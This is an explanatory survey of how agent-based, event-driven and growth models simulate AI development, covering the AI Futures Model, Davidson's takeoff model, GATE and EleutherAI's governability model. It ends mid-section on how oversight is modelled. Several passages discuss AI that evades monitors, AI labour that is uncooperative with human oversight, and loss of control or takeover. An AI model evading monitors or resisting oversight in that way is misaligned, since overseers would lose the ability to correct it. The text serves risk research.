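# Simulating the Development of AI: Agent-Based and Event-Driven Models and the Sensitivity of Their Results

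## What does it mean to simulate the development of AI?

A simulation of AI development is a computer program that starts with a simplified description of the world, such as how capable AI systems are and how well people can oversee them, and calculates how that description changes from month to month or year to year. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* (Hettinger, Kirlik and colleagues, 2015), a survey of methods for studying workplaces, describes simulation in general as a computer imitation of the real world that lets people experiment. This is appealing for studying AI because people cannot repeat the next ten years to see how else they might go.

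The usual alternative to simulation is to argue in words, which becomes difficult when the quantities affect each other. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, place AI among complex systems such as cities and financial markets, where feedback loops are common and a small change in how the parts interact can produce a very different whole. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives an example in *dynamical models of ai governability*. More advanced AI will be better at evading the monitors that look for misbehaviour. It will also be better at building monitors, provided it cooperates, and whether it cooperates depends partly on how well earlier monitors worked. Two people can accept all of this and still expect opposite outcomes, because the outcome depends on which effect is faster, and writing a simulation requires them to put a number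 on each effect.

### One run, step by step

The following toy model has most of the usual parts. The numbers are invented, and one step is one month.

1. Set the starting state. AI capability begins at 1, and developers catch 60% of the dangerous misbehaviour of their AI systems.
2. Let capability grow. It rises by 5%, to 1.05.
3. Let the agents act. Each of two companies compares itself with its rival. Neither is comfortably ahead, so both move staff from safety to research, and the share of misbehaviour they catch drops by one percentage point, to 59%.
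4. Check for events. The chance of a serious accident this month is 2% times capability times the share of misbehaviour that developers miss: 0.02 × 1.05 × 0.41, or about 0.9%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.37. An accident needed a number below 0.009, so there is none.
5. Update the state. The program stores the new values, along with any change that an event has made to the rules.
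6. Repeat from step 2 until month 120.
7. Record the ending.

By month 30 capability has reached 4.3, the companies catch only 30% of misbehaviour, and the monthly chance of an accident is about 6%. If the program draws 0.03 that month, an accident happens, and a regulator halves the growth of capability for a year and forces the companies to catch 50% of misbehaviour again. In another run with identical settings, the program draws 0.41 in month 30 and no accident happens. The accident might then happen in month 44, when capability is twice as high and the companies catch only 16% of misbehaviour.

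Capability and the share of misbehaviour that developers catch are *state variables*, quantities the program updates as it runs. That share is also a crude measure of *governance capacity*, the modelled ability of developers, regulators or governments to detect and correct dangerous AI behaviour. The 5% growth rate is a *parameter*, a number the modeller fixes before the program starts. A *run* is one execution of the model from start to finish, and the sequence of states it passes through is its *trajectory*. Many models also use the state to compute a *risk index*, a single number for how dangerous the situation is at that moment.

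The companies and the regulator are *agents*, simulated actors that choose what to do. An agent usually follows a short rule, as in step 3, but a language model can also make its choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play AI companies in a race. Each company can develop slowly and safely, or go faster and risk losing the final reward.

A *trigger* is the condition that makes an event happen. In the toy model the trigger is a random draw, but it could also be a date, such as the day a law comes into force, or a threshold, such as capability passing 5. If the trigger is random, the modeller has to supply a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The toy model's hazard rate rises from 0.9% to 6% a month over two and a half years.

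### Many runs

Modellers can learn very little from a single run, as the two accidents above show, so they produce an *ensemble*, which is many runs of one model with different random draws or parameters. The standard way to produce one is the *Monte Carlo method*, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times to obtain a distribution of results. In the toy model, one might replace the fixed 5% growth rate with a rate drawn between 2% and 8% for each of 10,000 runs, then count how many runs reach capability 5 without an accident.

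The central state variables in EleutherAI's model are two pools of AI labour, the work that AI systems put into building the next AI systems. One pool is cooperative with human oversight and the other is not. A parameter called "leakage" sets the rate at which cooperative work produces uncooperative systems by accident. EleutherAI draws the uncertain parameters at random, runs the model for each draw, and sorts the trajectories into good and bad futures by whether the uncooperative share of labour stays below 10%, a threshold it acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. It then plots the two groups as separate bands, each covering 85% of the runs in its group. With every parameter at its central estimate, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, but the ensemble includes plausible runs on both sides of the 10% threshold.

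The fraction of bad runs depends on the ranges from which the modeller drew values and the equations that turned the draws into outcomes, so it is only as good an estimate of the probability of a bad future as those choices are. Three kinds of uncertainty affect this estimate. Chance variation is the difference between runs that have the same parameters but different random draws. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the right value of a number in the model, such as the leakage rate. Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the model's equations and rules are right, for example whether leakage is constant.

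Running a model more times gives a better estimate of chance variation, and drawing its parameters from ranges that reflect what is known about them at least shows how parameter uncertainty affects the results. But no number of runs of one model will show that its structure is wrong. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for medical researchers, suggests building models with different structures and comparing their results.

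### Stocks, agents and events

Hettinger and colleagues break any simulation into a way to represent the variables, a way to update them and a way to advance the clock. Three families of techniques handle these parts differently.

System dynamics represents the world as *stocks* and *flows*. A stock is a total that fills and drains; Hettinger and colleagues compare it to a pail of water. The clock moves in equal steps, and at each step of length Δt the program computes

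new stock = old stock + Δt × (inflow − outflow).

The stock might be the amount of AI labour, or the accumulated set of monitors and audits that developers have in place. Flows can depend on stocks, which creates feedback loops. A loop is reinforcing if it amplifies a change, as when AI does research that improves AI, and balancing if it counteracts a change, as when accidents bring regulation that slows growth. Even a small model of this kind can have a tipping point. Hettinger and colleagues describe one by Rudolph and Repenning in which routine interruptions accumulate in an organisation and raise stress. Stress both helps and hurts the staff's ability to clear the backlog, and if the harm dominates, the backlog keeps growing until it ends in disaster, even though no single interruption was unusual. Models of stocks and flows tend to lose the differences between actors, for example by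 combining ten AI companies into one quantity called "the industry".

*Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) defines the approach as modelling a system as a collection of decision-makers, each of which assesses its own situation and acts on a set of rules. Nobody programs the overall result, which arises from the interactions. Bonabeau illustrates this with a party game for ten to forty people. Each player secretly picks two others, A and B, and moves so as to keep A between themselves and B. The players mill about aimlessly. If each player instead tries to stand between A and B, the crowd collapses into a tight knot within moments. Few people would guess this from the two rules. The worry about AI races is similar, that companies each following a sensible-looking rule, such as speeding up when a rival gets close, will together produce a pace that none of them wanted.

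Including agents takes extra work, because the modeller has to specify how each one behaves, and sometimes it is not worth it. Hettinger and colleagues mention a study of protective equipment among pesticide sprayers in Colombia, whose modellers decided against a full agent-based model because the farmers hardly influenced one another. AI companies and governments watch each other closely, so the case for including agents is much stronger when simulating AI development.

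An event-driven simulation moves from one event to the next and changes the model's state or rules at each. In the classic form, called discrete-event simulation, nothing changes between events, so the program can save computing time by skipping ahead to the next one. A typical use is modelling a hospital emergency department, where the events are arrivals, treatments and discharges. In a simulation of AI development, they might be the release or theft of a model, or the signing of a treaty. Discrete-event simulation is poor at representing what people think and decide. Hettinger and colleagues found seven simulations of workplace safety, of which six used system dynamics, one used agents, and none used discrete events.

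Many models mix the techniques because each suits a different part of AI development. Computing power and research effort grow more or less smoothly, so an equation can describe them. The leading companies and governments are better modelled as agents, because they are few, differ from one another and react to one another. Accidents and treaties happen suddenly, so they fit naturally as events. The toy model combines all three, with a growth equation, two companies that follow a rule, and an accident that changes the rules afterwards. The boundaries between the techniques are loose. Bonabeau points out that a set of differential equations, one for each actor, is already an agent-based model. The drawback of mixing is that every added part brings its own parameters, and for AI many of those are guesses.

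### Scenarios and games

The best-known depictions of the future of AI are written stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same premises. They present the story as "one of many possible futures", although they also aim for predictive accuracy. They have since explained that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

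Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, take a broader approach for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their five scenarios, published in July 2025, run year by year and have alternative endings. In "The Plateau", progress slows until a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors pull out, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, it succeeds, a second company publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. A simulation could include the same fork as a random event, but the modeller would have to specify the probability of each outcome, which a written scenario can leave open.

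The think tank Centre for Future Generations generated combinations systematically but relied on judgment to turn them into scenarios. It listed 25 factors, cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI research is automated and whether there is a binding international agreement, and considered all 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. Its team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. Some exclusions had nothing to do with likelihood. The team left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. That is a reasonable choice for a planning exercise, but it means that the number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is.

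The strength of a scenario is that it follows one path in detail, showing who learns what, and when, and how a frightened official might respond. With a simulation, anyone who has the program can change one assumption and run it again. To find out what the regulator in the toy model achieves, the modeller runs 10,000 trajectories with it and 10,000 without it, using the same random draws in both sets so that any difference in the results comes from the regulator. An author who removes the regulator from a story has to rewrite everything that follows and judge each consequence again.

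Translating a story into a model can also show where two views differ. EleutherAI finds that the plot of *AI 2027* implies a leakage rate that rises sharply, then falls steeply once developers become careful enough. EleutherAI's own model holds the rate constant. The group thinks leakage changes too much in the story and too little in its own model. That disagreement is much easier to resolve than one about whether the story sounds plausible.

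In a role-playing game, people make the decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of Intelligence Rising, a game whose players act as the leaders of states and organisations. Players can do things that the designers didn't anticipate. But each session takes a group of people several hours, and the same people can't play again as if for the first time, so it is hard to compare two policies cleanly. Different forms of simulation can also inform one another. *AI 2027*, for example, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises as well as numerical forecasts.

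### What modellers want from the exercise

Some modellers simulate the development of AI to forecast it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. Others want to compare policies. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulators should treat a policy as a hypothesis and test it in simulation first, since companies adapt to rules and may move the harm elsewhere. Such a comparison can be useful even when the model's forecast is poor, provided its errors affect the policies being compared in about the same way.

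A more modest aim is to find the conditions under which things go wrong. The classic defence of this aim is Bankes (1992), *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a note for the US research institute RAND. Bankes imagines a military that tries to build the ultimate combat simulation. The best experts take part and leave nothing out, and the program grows to several million lines and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Nobody can tell why it produces the results it does. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on a successor. For Bankes, the underlying problem is that the model can't be checked, not that it is large. Simulated wind tunnels are also huge, but they work because engineers can check them against experiments. Nobody can stage a world war several times to check a combat model. Adding detail makes such a model look more realistic but doesn't make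 up for the lack of experiments.

Bankes concluded that such models should be used differently. The journal version, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), defines exploratory modelling as using computational experiments to help people reason about systems with significant uncertainty. Each run shows what a set of assumptions implies, rather than predicting what will happen. The modeller tries many assumptions, and preferably several models, to find patterns that hold across all the plausible ones, or the worst cases that a policy has to survive. If a policy fails even under assumptions chosen to favour it, the exact numbers don't matter. *Sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much the result changes when an assumption changes, is often an afterthought in forecasting, but for Bankes it is the main result. The analyst ends up with an argument of the form "if we assume X, then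 Y follows", which has to persuade on its merits, not because a computer produced it.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this way of thinking to AI policy, using written scenarios and human ratings where Bankes would run a program. It argues that governments still begin by predicting crises and then prepare for the ones they predicted. Its example is Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the official risk register from 2008 to 2020 and the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. The paper proposes collecting many different kinds of AI crises, without weighting them by likelihood, and asking which government powers would help in most of them. Its pilot rated only 13 of 65 such powers, so its rankings are provisional.

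In practice the aims overlap. EleutherAI publishes predictions and hopes that a much better model could one day give early warning of loss of control. For now, it warns against treating its model's output as the one likely trajectory, and recommends using the model to find which uncertainties change the outcome. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the same model, also presents it as a way for people to examine their disagreements. People's estimates of the probability of an AI takeover range from under 1% to over 99%, and arguing about that number directly has been unproductive. Someone who disagrees with the model can instead change one parameter and see whether it affects the outcome.

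## How do the models make AI capability grow?

In the toy model, capability rose by 5% a month whatever anyone did. Serious models rarely fix the growth rate, because it is what people disagree about most. AI systems already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Most models calculate growth from the balance of these two effects. They differ in their assumptions about what research needs besides labour, how soon AI can supply that labour, and what determines how many chips developers can buy.

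### A growth equation with diminishing returns

Most of the models use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much developers get out of a given amount of computing, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = k × Rᵃ ÷ Sᵇ

The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent a is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers working side by side make less than twice the progress. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same research effort by 43%.

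For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, progress keeps slowing down if research effort stays constant. If companies double their research effort every year, growth in software efficiency settles at 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 doublings a year, or one doubling every 16 months. This exponential growth lasts only as long as the effort keeps doubling, and no company can double its staff every year for long.

AI could remove that limit. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to S and the equation becomes

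growth rate of S = k × Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

If a is larger than b, growth accelerates, and if it is smaller, growth fades. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| | Sixth doubling takes | Eleventh doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | 6 months | 3 months |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.8 | 2 years | 4 years |

With b = 0.4, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so modellers usually add a ceiling on efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines the two exponents into one parameter, r, which in this notation is a ÷ b. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and r falls as software approaches its physical limits.

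Progress could be extraordinarily fast for several years even if r is below 1, meaning that returns diminish fast enough to rule out runaway growth. Suppose r is 0.75, as in the bottom row of the table, and the switch from human to AI researchers suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. Growth immediately becomes about 16 times faster (100^0.6). It then slows so gradually that software efficiency would have to rise a millionfold before growth returned to its old pace.

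### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson built this feedback loop into the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the whole economy, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The research group Epoch AI wrote the model's code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a public version that lets visitors change the inputs. Many later models use parts of the Full Takeoff Model.

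Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to automate the tasks and could do so within a year if they tried, so the measure does not account for how slowly firms adopt new technology. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI systems that would replace people.

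The model measures progress in *effective compute*, the amount of computing that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the software. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good system with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. Effective compute in the largest training run is therefore a product of three things:

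effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

This is convenient because one number covers algorithms, chips and money, but it treats every new idea in AI as a reduction in the computing needed. Davidson assumes that some amount of computing, perhaps a vast one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. Anyone who thinks human-level AI needs an insight that no amount of computing could replace will disagree with this assumption.

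In Davidson's central case, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶, a 10,000-fold gap. Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for this number is thin. In humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship held far outside the range anyone has measured, a brain ten times larger would cover the whole gap in capability, which suggests AI would need about 100 times as much training compute. Davidson also considered the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much compute. He guessed that two more jumps of that size might be needed, which would make the gap about 100,000-fold. He settled on 10,000-fold but considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

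The model then simulates how quickly the world crosses the gap. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential and increase their spending faster. Human investment in hardware research, for instance, starts to grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%. AI also takes over a growing share of the research, which speeds it up further. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output is at least 1 ÷ (1 − x) times what it was. It can be higher because AI labour on the automated tasks is plentiful and partly makes up for scarce human labour on the others. Under Davidson's best guess about how far one kind of work can make up for another, output is at most (1 ÷ (1 − x))³ times what it was. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters by between 4 and 64. The same formula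 applies to research output.

Davidson built the estimate in stages, which makes it easier to see what each part contributes. A rough calculation without automation gave 8 years to cross the gap, and a more careful simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gave 12. Adding automation reduced the central case to 5 years. A Monte Carlo analysis then gave a median of 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median was lower than the central case partly because the sampling excluded combinations of a very large gap and human-level AI that is easy to train, and partly because in many runs AI research was easier to automate than other work.

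The feedback loop shortened the central case by a factor of about two and a half, but the size of the gap matters at least as much. Davidson calculated that if the gap were only 100-fold, rising investment could cross it in two or three years without any help from AI.

### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

The timeline forecasts published with *AI 2027* instead extrapolated AI systems' performance on tests to estimate when they would reach the level of a *superhuman coder*, an AI as productive as a company's coding staff would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best coder and working 30 times as fast.

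One method used the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. The forecasters estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would have and extended the trend in time horizons until it reached that length.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the trend. If the horizon doubles every six months, it takes five years to grow a thousandfold. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes a little over three years, and the horizon becomes infinite after five. The argument for the accelerating curve is that AI systems will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon has to reach infinity. Even if that is right, the acceleration may not have begun yet. With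 the median settings, the method's forecast for the superhuman coder was January 2027 on an accelerating trend and September 2028 on a plain exponential one.

The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with RE-Bench, METR's collection of AI research-engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI systems would reach top scores on it. They then listed what would still separate such a system from a superhuman coder, such as handling large and messy codebases or working without quick feedback, and estimated how long each gap would take to close. This method allows for the possibility that AI systems do better on tests than at real work. However, it relies more on judgment, and a forecaster who overlooks a gap will get a date that is too early.

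Both methods modeled AI's contribution to research as a multiplier on the pace of progress. The forecasters also used a multiplier for the period after the superhuman coder. For each further milestone, they estimated how long people alone would take to reach it, then divided that time by the multiplier. If people alone would need four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months.

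This was wrong because a multiplier of 2 doubled the growth rate for as long as it lasted. In the growth equation, extra research effort uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the benefit shrinks. The forecasters had in effect left out b when they calculated AI's contribution. They later acknowledged the mistake and concluded that they had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Correcting both errors made their median date about two years later.

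### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasts around the growth equation in December 2025. The resulting AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and follows one leading company. Each pass through the loop works roughly like this:

1. Read the inputs for the date, which are the company's human workforce and its stock of computing. The modellers supply both as fixed series. The company splits its computing in constant proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders.
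2. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
3. Convert effective compute into the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that by default levels off at 105%, so that AI reaches 100% at a finite level of capability.
4. Combine human and AI coders into total coding labour. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, so a shortage of labour on one task holds up the rest. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns: four times as many do roughly the work of two coders for every one before.
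5. Combine coding labour with experiment compute to get the number of useful experiments. Extra coders contribute less and less if the company has no extra chips to run their experiments on.
6. Multiply by *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This gives R, the research effort.
7. Use the growth equation to update software efficiency, then go back to step 1 for the next date.

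The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the modellers used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute reaching it would take.

After that, faster coding helps less and less, because experiments also need chips, and research taste becomes the main driver of progress. The modellers assume that a top human researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the human researchers it surpasses. The company's overall taste therefore rises slowly at first, while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and then much faster. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* matches the best human taste and makes the human researchers unnecessary. The last milestone is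 superintelligence, which the modellers define as AI whose lead over the best humans, on virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Whether the final stretch is explosive depends on nearly the same comparison as in the simple equation. Suppose coding and computing stay fixed, and research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. If m is greater than b, better taste produces software gains that improve taste faster than ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of AI's contribution takes less time than the last. With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the median case does not meet this condition, and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. Many other runs still reach superintelligence quickly because the company's computing keeps growing.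 Across all runs, 26% went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years.

The model's median date for the Automated Coder is late 2030 with Lifland's values and 2029 with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers. Neither took the output as his final forecast. Lifland moved his forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

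### A version with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has so many parts that it is hard to tell which ones matter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces it to eight parameters. The simpler model leaves out the time horizon and doesn't treat research taste separately. Human researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets ten times as many people when 90% of tasks are automated, and a hundred times as many when 99% are. The share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%.

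These are its assumptions, most of which are educated guesses:

| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of AI research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Rise in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | about 4.5 to 67 times |
| Exponent on labour, as a share of the exponents on labour and computing | 12% to 35% |
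| Sum of the exponents on labour and computing | 0.8 to 1 |
| How quickly improvements get harder to find (b) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The exponent on labour comes out between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by about two and a half. Even so, the model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and by 2035 most runs have 300 to 3,000 times the research output. The model has no mechanism for runaway growth, so very fast progress in these models doesn't require one. Computing also grows quickly and contributes directly to research.

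The row on automation from 50% to 73% is the least settled. It has the same role as Davidson's 10,000-fold gap. Under METR's range, going from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating 99% requires between about 8,000 and about 80 billion times as much effective compute. Davidson's figure covers all cognitive work, so its match with the lower end may be a coincidence. Three years of further research had done little to narrow the range.

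METR concludes that the results of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification. This suggests that the details the simpler model drops, such as the separate treatment of taste, have little effect on the results. The comparison gives less support to the assumptions that both models share, especially that a single quantity, effective compute, determines how much of the work AI can do.

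### The 2026 versions

Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to set the requirement for the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers.

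The uplift method has a simple version that can be worked out by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift in August 2026 was 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The resulting date is spring 2028, close to the mid-2028 median that Kokotajlo had reached by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The weak point is the starting uplift of 2, which draws on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would matter less for the doubling time, which depends on how the estimates change. But if the staff have become more enthusiastic as well as more productive, the estimated doubling time is too short.

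The same update delays the benefit of software improvements. Earlier versions applied each improvement at once, but in the August version the company must first train new models, which takes time and computing power. This reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff.

The most recent version found, from November 2026, keeps the model and its parameter ranges but discards most of the runs. It responds to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by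 November.

They then kept only the runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution had been growing more slowly than in most runs that reach 1.7. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

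Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, because it updates all the parameters together and preserves the links between them. But here it leaves only a few, unusual runs from the original ensemble. If the model missed the acceleration because its equations are wrong, the surviving runs have the same wrong equations, with parameter values that happen to compensate up to November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation and reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

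### GATE and the economics of investment

In the AI Futures Model, the company's computing grows along a path that the modellers set in advance. In Davidson's model, investors respond to AI, but at preset rates once a threshold is crossed. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the world economy and determines the amount of investment within the model.

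Investment buys chips and pays for research into hardware and software, which together produce effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises economic output, and part of the extra output is invested in AI again. Hardware and software each follow the growth equation, with research spending in place of R, and each has a maximum. When software has completed half the doublings between its starting level and its maximum, it grows at half the rate the basic equation would give.

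GATE takes the step from effective compute to automation from Davidson and lets users choose the size of the gap. It adds a trade-off between the computing used to train an AI system and the computing used to run it. A system can often do harder tasks if it gets more computing time on each one, for example to produce many attempts and pick the best. In one of Epoch AI's examples, running a system with 100 times as much computing has the same effect as training it with 10 times as much. This substitution only works within limits, so developers can't avoid large training runs altogether.

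A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker, chooses spending for the whole economy to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. The planner gives up some consumption now to buy chips if the expected gains are large enough. In the basic version, the planner also knows what is coming, so the prospect of full automation raises investment years before AI can do most of the work. Two costs limit expansion. Chips lose about 30% of their value each year, and the cost of adding to the stock rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, because factories and specialised equipment take years to build.

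In an optional extension, the planner doesn't know which automation curve is the true one. It starts with several that are identical so far, some of which flatten out before AI can do everything, and rules curves out as evidence comes in. This uncertainty reduces and delays investment. The true curve always reaches full automation, however, so the extension can show what happens if investors wrongly fear that AI will stall, but not if they bet on full automation and AI does stall.

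The main advantage of the economic approach is that investment responds to returns. When a model fixes the growth of computing in advance, computing can grow faster than anyone would pay for, or stay flat when the profits from expanding would be enormous. But *GATE* has a benevolent planner choose investment, which is a poor way to represent AI companies that are racing one another. It can't represent a company that overspends because it fears its rival, or one that keeps its best system to itself. It also has no prices or wages that could be compared with those in real markets.

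### What the models leave out

None of the models includes training data as a separate input. The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Davidson and Epoch AI leave it out. If developers run short of good data, progress will be slower than the models predict, particularly for tasks where AI has to learn from the physical world and every example costs money. Synthetic data may make up for the shortage in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the omission probably matters more for forecasts of general automation than of automated coding.

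The models account for experiments in different ways. The *AI 2027* forecasts counted only labour, which made progress look too easy, and adding experiment compute to the AI Futures Model made its median about a year later. GATE includes all research inputs in a single category of research spending. None of the models deals well with the time experiments take. Some take months however many chips and researchers a company has, because one step has to finish before the next can start. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, adjusted for this by hand in August 2026, giving a quarter of his simulation runs a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at almost everything. According to GATE's documentation, the time it takes to move data between chips could also severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ operations. A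 model that counts only total effective compute can't represent this limit.

The models mostly represent energy indirectly. A modeller who expects power shortages can assume slower growth in computing, as METR does after 2029, but the assumed shortage can't respond to anything else in the model. GATE explicitly limits computing based on the heat it would release. The limit corresponds to using 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives each year, which is so far above present use that it can't affect the next few years. Electricity supply could affect them, and Epoch AI lists it among future improvements.

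Other omissions may make forecasts too slow. In the AI Futures Model, AI can't speed up chip design or production, so both Lifland and Halstead adjusted their forecasts towards a faster takeoff. GATE leaves out AI's effect on science and technology outside AI, which Epoch AI says may make its growth estimates too conservative. A model with fewer omissions therefore wouldn't necessarily give later dates.

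Political reaction is the hardest omission to correct. GATE users can add a tax on chips or a cap on training runs, but they have to choose when it begins, because the model doesn't simulate what would lead a government to impose one. The AI Futures forecasters now state that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but it also means that a forecast can fail because people believe it and slow development in response. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates together with a call for an industry-wide pause. If governments and companies agreed to one, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive later than forecast even if every equation in the model were right.

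## How do they represent the ability to oversee and govern AI?

None of the growth models in the previous section has a variable for how well people can oversee AI. Two runs with identical growth in capability could therefore represent a future in which developers can check and correct AI systems and one in which nobody can. Models that include governance capacity represent it in ways that range from a fixed label to a set of equations in which AI does most of the overseeing.

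### Labels and gaps

The simplest way to represent governance is to give each scenario a label. For example, each scenario from the Centre for Future Generations either has a binding international agreement on AI or doesn't. A programmer can do the same by running a simulation once with "strong" governance, in which developers catch 80% of misbehaviour, and once with "weak" governance, in which they catch 40%. This method is easy to explain, but nothing that happens during the run can make oversight better or worse.

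Another option is a number that grows, usually more slowly than capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability-control gap:

gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it

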